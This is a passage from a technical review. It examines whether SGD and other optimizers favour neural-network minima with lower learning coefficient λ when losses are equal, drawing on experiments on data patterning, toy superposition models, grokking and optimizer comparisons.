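On Almost Nested, λ̂ changed as planned and all 100 new networks learned to count. On Almost Equal, Wang and Murfet meant to raise λ̂ for counting, but it fell for both rules. It fell more for nesting, so the difference still moved in the intended direction, and more networks learned nesting. They suggest that the prediction may have failed because it assumes tiny changes to the data, and theirs were large. By their count, about 0.5% of random strings are almost nested and about 3.7% are almost equal. In the new datasets, these strings make up roughly 37% and 70% of the false examples.

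In both cases, the rule whose λ̂ fell relative to the other's became more common. This is the best evidence from repeated runs that λ might affect which solution training reaches, because the prediction came before the retraining. Wang and Murfet count it as further support for the match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, but they write that this match "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

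Wang and Murfet's argument concerns how λ̂ changes from one dataset to another. But if SGD prefers the solution with lower λ when the loss is equal, counting should also have the lower λ on the original data, where it was more common. They plot λ̂ for both kinds of network on the original data, but do not say which is lower or whether that matches the frequencies. Without this comparison, the experiment can show that λ̂ and frequency change together, but not that SGD preferred the solution with lower λ on the original data.

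### Other effects of the new examples

Changing the data also changes the gradients from the first step of training, which could explain the results without λ. To reject `(())))`, a network has to detect two extra closing brackets at the end. Nothing earlier in the string violates nesting, so a nesting check provides no more information than an accurate count. A network can reject `))()` either by counting accurately or by detecting that closing brackets come too early. The Almost Nested data may therefore favour accurate counting from the start, while the Almost Equal data adds training pressure to detect misplaced brackets.

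Another experiment in *Patterning* shows that this direct effect can be strong. Wang and Murfet trained small language models and changed the weight of tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text. Setting the weight of the strongest cases to zero almost entirely prevented the models from forming the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made these heads form earlier. The heads lower the loss on exactly those tokens, so removing the tokens removes most of the gradient that builds the heads. This explains the result without assuming a preference between equal-loss solutions.

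Susceptibility can also reflect a change in curvature that leaves λ the same. Suppose the training loss is w² and the loss on one example is 2w². Giving that example more weight makes the loss steeper around the minimum, so the sampled parameters stay closer to it and their average loss on the original data falls. The susceptibility is therefore negative, although λ is 1/2 before and after. The formula does not account for the change in the loss being averaged. This may be another reason why λ̂ did not change as planned on the Almost Equal data.

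The λ̂ measurements also depend on curvature, as they do in modular arithmetic. With Wang and Murfet's settings (nβ = 100 and a tether strength of 500), raising the curvature in one direction from 0.5 to 5 increases that direction's contribution to λ̂ from 0.05 to 0.25. New examples that made the loss steeper around a nesting solution would therefore raise λ̂ there without changing λ.

The 15 networks had also trained on the original data, so they may not be at a minimum of the loss on the new data. With these settings, a leftover gradient of length 0.3 lowers λ̂ by about 1.8 where the loss is linear. This could explain part of the fall for both rules on the Almost Equal data.

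The fall to 0.004 is too large to be in much doubt, but the strength of the evidence for the smaller shift, the rise from 0.310 to 0.497, depends on how many runs were independent. If all 100 networks on each dataset were independent and each followed one rule completely, the rise would be nearly three times its standard error of 0.07. But the networks shared ten sets of starting weights. If the starting weights alone determined each result, there would be only ten independent results per dataset, and the standard error would be about 0.2, as large as the rise. Starting weights and data order had about equal influence in Li and colleagues' networks, so the real uncertainty probably lies between these two estimates.

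### Frequencies that do not follow volume

The number of runs that end at each minimum need not follow λ, as the one-parameter loss with a quartic and a quadratic minimum showed. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) adds that even a basin with almost no volume can attract many runs if the gradients around it steer SGD toward it.

SGD noise can also favour a narrower, shallower minimum. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a two-parameter training loss with two minima. The deeper, broader one exists only because of how the training sample differs from the full population. SGD ended at the other one, where the gradients varied less from batch to batch. Over 100 starting points, SGD had a lower average test loss than full-gradient descent or gradient descent with added noise.

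The minima in this example have unequal losses, so it does not test the effect of λ. It still shows that counting how many runs end at each minimum does not measure the minimum's volume, because SGD is affected by differences between training examples that do not appear in the average loss.

Selecting which runs to include in a comparison can also hide dependence on the starting point. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares trained networks with samples from the Bayesian posterior, using ten networks per setting. With a simplified linear form of attention, the networks trained with Adam fell into two groups with different test losses. The main comparison uses only the group with the lower loss, on the grounds that the posterior does not depend on the starting point. This is a fair test of a theory of the best minimum, but it leaves out the runs where Adam and the posterior disagreed.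 With ordinary softmax attention, every run reached the best minimum.

### Stages in a toy model of superposition

A different kind of experiment follows single runs from one plateau in the loss to the next. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that has to squeeze six inputs through two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network computes

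f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Only one input is active at a time. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input, and at many of the plateaus the tips of the longest arrows form a regular polygon.

At the hexagon, the network represents all six inputs. Its 18 parameters are fixed except for a rotation of the whole figure, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the network ignores one input. Small changes to that input's arrow and bias do not affect the loss, which frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7. In a variant called 5⁺, the ignored input has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs that value for it. This fixes the three parameters again and lowers the loss slightly.

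Chen and colleagues approximate the free energy as nL + λ log n + c, where c comes mainly from the prior. The table uses their values for a dataset of n = 1,000 examples.

| Solution | Loss L | λ | Free energy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 120.7 |
| 5⁺ | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 113.3 |

The posterior favours the pentagon for its lower λ when there are few examples, then changes to favouring the hexagon for its lower loss as the number of examples grows. The formula predicts this change at n = 601, or at about 445 without the constant. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior on ten datasets of each size and found the change between 600 and 700.

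The SGD runs used 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20. One set started near a four-sided configuration, chosen so that SGD would pass through solutions with high loss. Fewer than ten of 30 such runs jumped between plateaus. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. Whenever SGD jumped, the loss fell and λ̂ rose.

SGD does not match the posterior on two of these jumps. At n = 1,000, the free energies in the table make the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from one to the other. They suggest that barriers or distance can block such a move, or that it may be rare. The free energies also make the pentagon about 30 times as probable as 5⁺, yet SGD did move from the pentagon to 5⁺. As in modular arithmetic, SGD can move to a lower loss however λ changes.

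Chen and colleagues say that jumps during SGD training and jumps in the posterior need not be related. Their weaker hypothesis is that for every jump SGD makes, the posterior makes the same jump at some number of examples, n. When the loss falls and λ rises, the free-energy formula usually gives such an n, because the lower loss outweighs the higher λ once n is large enough. A reply in the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus*, the launch post of a research group that applies singular learning theory, also calls the link "not obvious" and gives a rise in λ as the main condition for it.

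The hypothesis could be true even if SGD had no preference for low λ. A network that starts with a simple, poor fit and improves in stages will usually need to constrain more of its parameters at each stage, so λ will rise as the loss falls. Deep linear networks also learn in stages under plain gradient descent, one singular value at a time. The early plateaus have low λ because of where training begins and which improvements come first, and SGD leaves them as soon as it finds a direction that lowers the loss.

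The value of λ on a plateau is also uncertain. Levine notes that the loss falls in some directions from a plateau at a saddle, so the volume of parameters with loss below a small tolerance does not shrink to zero and the definition of λ does not apply. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates of λ at some of their most degenerate configurations unless they adjusted the sampler, but they argue that the ranking is still correct.

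Testing the equal-loss claim in this model requires two solutions with the same loss and different λ that SGD can reach from the same starting weights. No two of the three solutions with exact coefficients have the same loss. The hexagon and 5⁺ have the same λ, and the pentagon has a different one.

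## Do initialization scale, learning rate and optimizer change the outcome?

The network and training data determine the loss function, and therefore the learning coefficient λ at every minimum. If SGD always ended at the solution with the lowest λ among those with equal loss, it would reach the same solution at any learning rate and from any starting weights. If changing a training setting changes the solution reached on the same data, that counts against a rule based on λ alone. Defenders of the rule can reply that the setting acts as a temperature, or that the run stopped before it settled.

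Under Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the long-run odds of minimum A against minimum B are a constant times T^(λ_A − λ_B) when the two have equal losses and multiplicities. If SGD noise were isotropic, with a variance of 1 per example, SGD's temperature would be η/(2b) at learning rate η and batch size b. The table shows the effect of temperature on the odds when λ_A is 0.5 lower than λ_B, using a batch size of 128 and ignoring the constant.

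| Learning rate | Temperature | Odds in its favour at equal loss | Extra loss that cancels its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 160 to 1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 51 to 1 | 0.0015 |

A higher learning rate acts as a higher temperature, which weakens the preference for low λ when the losses are exactly equal. It also lets the minimum with the lower λ be favored despite a larger disadvantage in loss. Temperature can therefore explain a shift in either direction, and predicting which one requires the final losses. With a gap of 10 in λ, a tenfold change in temperature changes the equal-loss odds by a factor of ten billion, so this explanation is hard to refute unless someone has measured λ. But going back to the old learning rate should bring back the minimum that was favored before, because a process at equilibrium doesn't depend on its earlier learning rates.

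### Two results on learning rate

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Yuandong Tian trained two-layer networks with Adam on 3,225 of the 16,129 pairs in addition modulo 127. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the hidden neurons learned single-frequency waves, which generalise, but at 0.005 they learned features that do not generalise.

Tian explains this with an energy that measures how strongly a hidden neuron's activity correlates with the answers. Each neuron increases this energy during the main phase of feature learning. With enough data, the energy's peaks are the generalising waves. When data are scarce, there are also memorising peaks, which are higher than the generalising ones. Small steps keep a neuron near a generalising peak, but large steps can carry it to a memorising one.

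The network does reach a different solution on the same data, but Tian compares the runs by energy, not at equal training loss. Tian used 1,024 hidden neurons in a companion experiment. At that width, a network for modulus 127 has 390,144 weights to fit 409,575 training outputs, so a solution that ignores the rule would generally leave some squared error. Tian expects that, when data are scarce, weights will move to higher-energy solutions if training lasts long enough, so the runs at 0.001 and 0.002 may not have settled.

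Cullen and colleagues found that higher learning rates made grokking less severe and lowered the peak that λ̂ reaches before the network generalises. They suggest that higher rates steer training away from regions with high λ, but stress that they have not derived this from the dynamics of SGD.

| | Tian | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 127 | 53 |
| Training pairs | 3,225 (20%) | about 1,124 (40%) |
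| Optimizer | Adam | not named, discussed as SGD |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.005 | varied from a baseline of 0.0001 |
| Effect of a higher rate | memorising instead of generalising features | less severe grokking, lower peak of λ̂ |
| Final losses matched | no | no |

Severity is the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. Cullen and colleagues set it to zero for any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy, so a network that memorised the training data and never generalised would score the same as one that generalised at once. A higher learning rate also covers the same path in fewer epochs, which shortens the delay before generalisation even if the final solution is the same. Faster training alone would not lower the peak of λ̂, although checkpoints every 100 epochs could miss the top of a brief peak. Neither severity nor the peak of λ̂ shows that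 the learning rate changed the final solution.

The two experiments differ less in their amount of training data than the percentages suggest. Tian proves that the generalising peaks remain when the number of training pairs exceeds some multiple of M log M, where M is the modulus, and both experiments used a little over five times M log M. The optimizer and the range of learning rates more likely explain the different results. At a learning rate of 0.005, Adam can move every weight by about 0.005 per step even when the gradients are tiny.

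Higher learning rates can also have both effects in the same setup. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained small transformers with AdamW on addition modulo 97, using four seeds at each rate.

| Learning rate | Steps to first reach 95% validation accuracy | Steps to stay above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (three of four runs) | 7,633 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 6,044 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 7,769 |

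The networks generalised sooner at higher learning rates but were less able to keep generalising. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), all five AdamW runs with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 1 ended near chance accuracy. Neither experiment matched the final losses. A higher rate may speed up generalisation until the steps become too large to stay near the solution, so the results of Tian and of Cullen and colleagues need not conflict.

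If the memorising solution has the higher λ, Tian's result is in the direction the temperature formula predicts at equal loss. But the formula assumes isotropic noise, and Adam rescales the noise separately for each weight.

### λ̂ under different SGD settings

Lau and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 photographs, varying one SGD setting at a time with five seeds for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most cases, so the final losses were close but not exactly equal.

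At exactly equal loss, a higher temperature should weaken the preference for low λ, so a Bayesian account of this pattern has to rely on small remaining differences in loss. The runs in the learning-rate comparison had also made unequal progress, because they all took 30,000 steps but at rates from 0.005 to 0.2. With cross-entropy, the loss and the curvature both keep falling late in training, so a run at a low rate may have a higher λ̂ only because it has made less progress.

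As in modular arithmetic, λ̂ was sensitive to curvature. With 3,000 sampler steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, a quadratic direction contributes about 0.46 to λ̂ when its curvature is 1, 0.12 when it is 0.1, and 0.01 when it is 0.01.

The batch-size comparison is cleaner because every run took 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Smaller batches, which add noise, still gave a lower λ̂. This is good evidence that SGD noise favours solutions with low λ̂, but the underlying preference could be for low curvature rather than low λ.

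Lau and colleagues also tried entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimise the local free energy. Over 80 repetitions on handwritten digits, it ended at lower λ̂ than plain SGD. This network therefore seems to have solutions with lower λ̂ than those SGD usually finds. However, they compared the optimizers at the end of training, not at equal loss.

### Initialization scale

Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok* drew attention to the size of the initial weights in 2022. According to Tian's summary, networks with small initial weights generalised regardless of weight decay, while networks with large initial weights needed regularisation and generalised slowly if it was weak. Training loss plotted against weight norm forms an L-shaped curve, and networks along its flat part fit the training data about equally well, so they can be compared at roughly equal loss.

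Kumar and colleagues (2024) described grokking as a change from lazy training, the early phase in which the network's features stay fixed, to rich training, in which it learns new features. They observed this with plain SGD and no regularisation. Their account describes how a single run changes over time, so it doesn't compare final solutions at equal loss.

Tian's theory offers a reason why initialization scale matters. When the output weights start small, the first gradients that reach the hidden layer mainly carry information about the answers, whereas large output weights make these gradients mostly noise, so the hidden layer learns features only later, from the weaker signal that weight decay produces. Starting the output weights at zero sped up feature learning for moduli of 41, 89 and 127. In such cases initialization changes how long feature learning is delayed, which a rule based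 on λ does not predict anyway. But without weight decay or label noise, a network that fits the data exactly while still lazy stays at that solution.

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, varied the degree of laziness by dividing the network's output by a constant γ. Training is lazy when γ is small and rich when it is large. For a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, dividing the output by γ has the same effect as dividing every weight by γ^(1/L). In these rescaled weights, training starts from smaller values and a learning rate of η becomes η/γ^(2/L). This explains why they found that the best learning rate grows as γ^(2/L) when γ is large.

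Rescaling the coordinates does not change λ, so γ affects the starting point and step size but not the λ of any solution. A rule based on λ alone therefore predicts that training will favor the same solution for every γ. This calculation omits a fixed correction that Atanasov and colleagues subtract to make the output start at zero.

In image experiments by Atanasov and colleagues, networks with large γ did at least as well as those with γ = 1 if they trained long enough. Beyond a certain γ, the networks also learned similar functions and internal representations. Large γ looked worse after shorter training, so part of the apparent effect of initialization came from unfinished runs. But Atanasov and colleagues used fresh data at every step, so they did not compare minima of one fixed training loss. They also did not match final losses across γ. They cite earlier work by Petrini and colleagues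 in which strong feature learning hurt performance when networks reused the same data.

In the two-layer linear networks described earlier, the relative scale of the layers' starting weights changes how often gradient flow ends at the higher λ. This result is cleaner because every run reaches exactly zero loss and there is no noise that could act as a temperature, so neither of the defenders' replies can explain it.

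### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent (NGD) multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to movement in each direction in parameter space. It therefore takes relatively large steps in flat directions. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two optimizers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Across a range of sizes, networks trained with NGD had higher λ̂ and a higher Hessian trace than those trained with SGD.

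In practice NGD needs smoothing, which adds a constant to the diagonal of F so that the inverse stays finite. With heavy smoothing, NGD becomes SGD with a different learning rate. Saghir and colleagues found that λ̂ fell as they increased the smoothing, as one would expect if the inverse Fisher matrix causes the difference.

In another experiment, a network was trained with SGD until λ̂ levelled off, then one copy continued with SGD and another with NGD. λ̂ often rose after the switch to NGD, and rose faster at higher NGD learning rates. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold did not increase λ̂, so larger steps alone do not explain the rise.

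But this control also made the training loss drop sharply, so the shared starting point was not yet a minimum. NGD may have raised λ̂ by fitting the data more closely, since λ often rises as the loss falls. Saghir and colleagues do not report matching the final losses, so their experiments do not show which solutions the optimizers prefer when the loss is equal.

A calculation with one weight shows that NGD could prefer higher λ even at equal loss. Suppose the model's output is Q(w) and the targets have label noise of variance 1. Near a minimum, the Fisher information and the gradient variance on one example are both F = Q′(w)². The NGD step divides the gradient by F, so its noise has variance η²/(bF). For small steps, the long-run density is then proportional to

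F(w) exp(−L(w)/T), with T = η/(2b)

This is the tempered posterior multiplied by F, and F is zero at a degenerate minimum. Integrating over each valley gives:

| Minimum | λ | Posterior weight | Weight under NGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, Q = w | 1/2 | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Quartic, Q = w² | 1/4 | T^(1/4) | T^(3/4) |

As T falls, the posterior favours the quartic minimum, whereas NGD favours the quadratic one. Smoothing, which the calculation leaves out, would weaken this effect. NGD nearly rescales steps by the inverse noise covariance. The calculation also shows that Mandt and colleagues' result on this rescaling is limited, because the covariance is not constant near a degenerate minimum.

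### Adam and Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, changes each weight matrix by an equal amount in all the directions its gradient contains. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), networks grokked after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. These averages measure speed and don't compare the final solutions at equal loss.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) has the most relevant measurements of λ̂, from a comparison of seven optimizers. The networks were one-block transformers that had learned addition modulo 113, with validation accuracies of 98% to 100%. Shirodkar estimated λ̂ separately for the feed-forward layers and the attention layers, each time sampling only the weights in those layers. The table gives medians over three seeds for five of the optimizers.

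| Optimizer | λ̂, feed-forward | λ̂, attention |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 624 |
| AdamW | 23 | 352 |
| AdamW, matched hyperparameters | 55 | 634 |
| Muon | 17 | 175 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 146 |

SGD had by far the highest λ̂ in the feed-forward layers. Estimates differed by a factor of 30 between networks with the same data and architecture, which should not happen if λ alone decided the outcome. But the SGD runs had no weight decay, which Shirodkar gives as the reason for their high estimate. The networks also had similar validation accuracy, but their training losses were not matched.

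With a modified version of Adam, the feed-forward estimate was only 0.4. Weight decay had shrunk the input to the feed-forward layers until it no longer depended on the numbers being added, so the network solved the task without those layers. Together, the optimizer and weight decay produced a different solution to the same task.

The ranking of SGD and AdamW can also reverse. In another experiment, Shirodkar trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to imitate a network with four, using weight decay throughout. Both optimizers switched off spare neurons when the targets were exact. When the targets were noisy, SGD still switched them off, but AdamW used them to fit the noise, so the losses were not matched. It is therefore too early to claim that one optimizer generally prefers lower λ than the other.

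Wang also found that AdamW and Muon produced different networks. When the networks first generalised, the largest singular value of their weights was about 16 with AdamW and 5.5 with Muon. AdamW concentrated the number representations in a few frequencies, while Muon spread them almost evenly. Wang did not estimate λ or match the losses. Using more frequencies does not necessarily mean a higher λ, since λ̂ was similar in the 2023 modular addition experiments for networks with four to seven copies of the rule.

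Using the same hyperparameters for two optimizers does not make the comparison fair. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), AdamW grokked addition modulo 97 in all three runs, but SGD with the same learning rate and weight decay stayed near chance even on the training data. Stopping both optimizers at the same step can also mislead, because a model can lose accuracy after grokking. In Wang's main experiment, AdamW lost accuracy and Muon did not, whereas *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* found the reverse. Muon's steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows the singular values of a deep linear network oscillating around their targets, so a Muon run with a fixed learning rate may never settle.

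Theory also predicts that different optimizers will reach different solutions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, Adam tends toward the largest margin relative to the largest single weight, whereas gradient descent tends toward the largest margin relative to the ordinary weight norm. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that Muon and a simplified form of Adam converge to different solutions in a simple setting. These theorems describe the limit of long training and do not compare optimizers at equal loss after a finite number of steps. With cross-entropy, the weights also grow without bound in that limit, so λ is undefined there.

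*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares Muon and Adam theoretically at exactly the same loss in a solvable classification problem. At every loss level below random guessing, Muon's outputs have a higher effective rank than Adam's, meaning that they spread more evenly over different directions. The optimizer therefore changes the solution even at equal loss, but these solutions are points on the way to a minimum, and effective rank does not determine λ.

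*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) tested whether AdamW can reproduce Muon's results at some learning rate, as it should if the optimizer only sets the temperature. The paper measured how fast the rank of a network's internal activity grows with the network's width. In the clearest comparison, the growth exponent was at most 0.44 for AdamW and at least 0.80 for Muon across the learning rates tested. The networks did not have matched losses, but the gap is hard to attribute to temperature alone.
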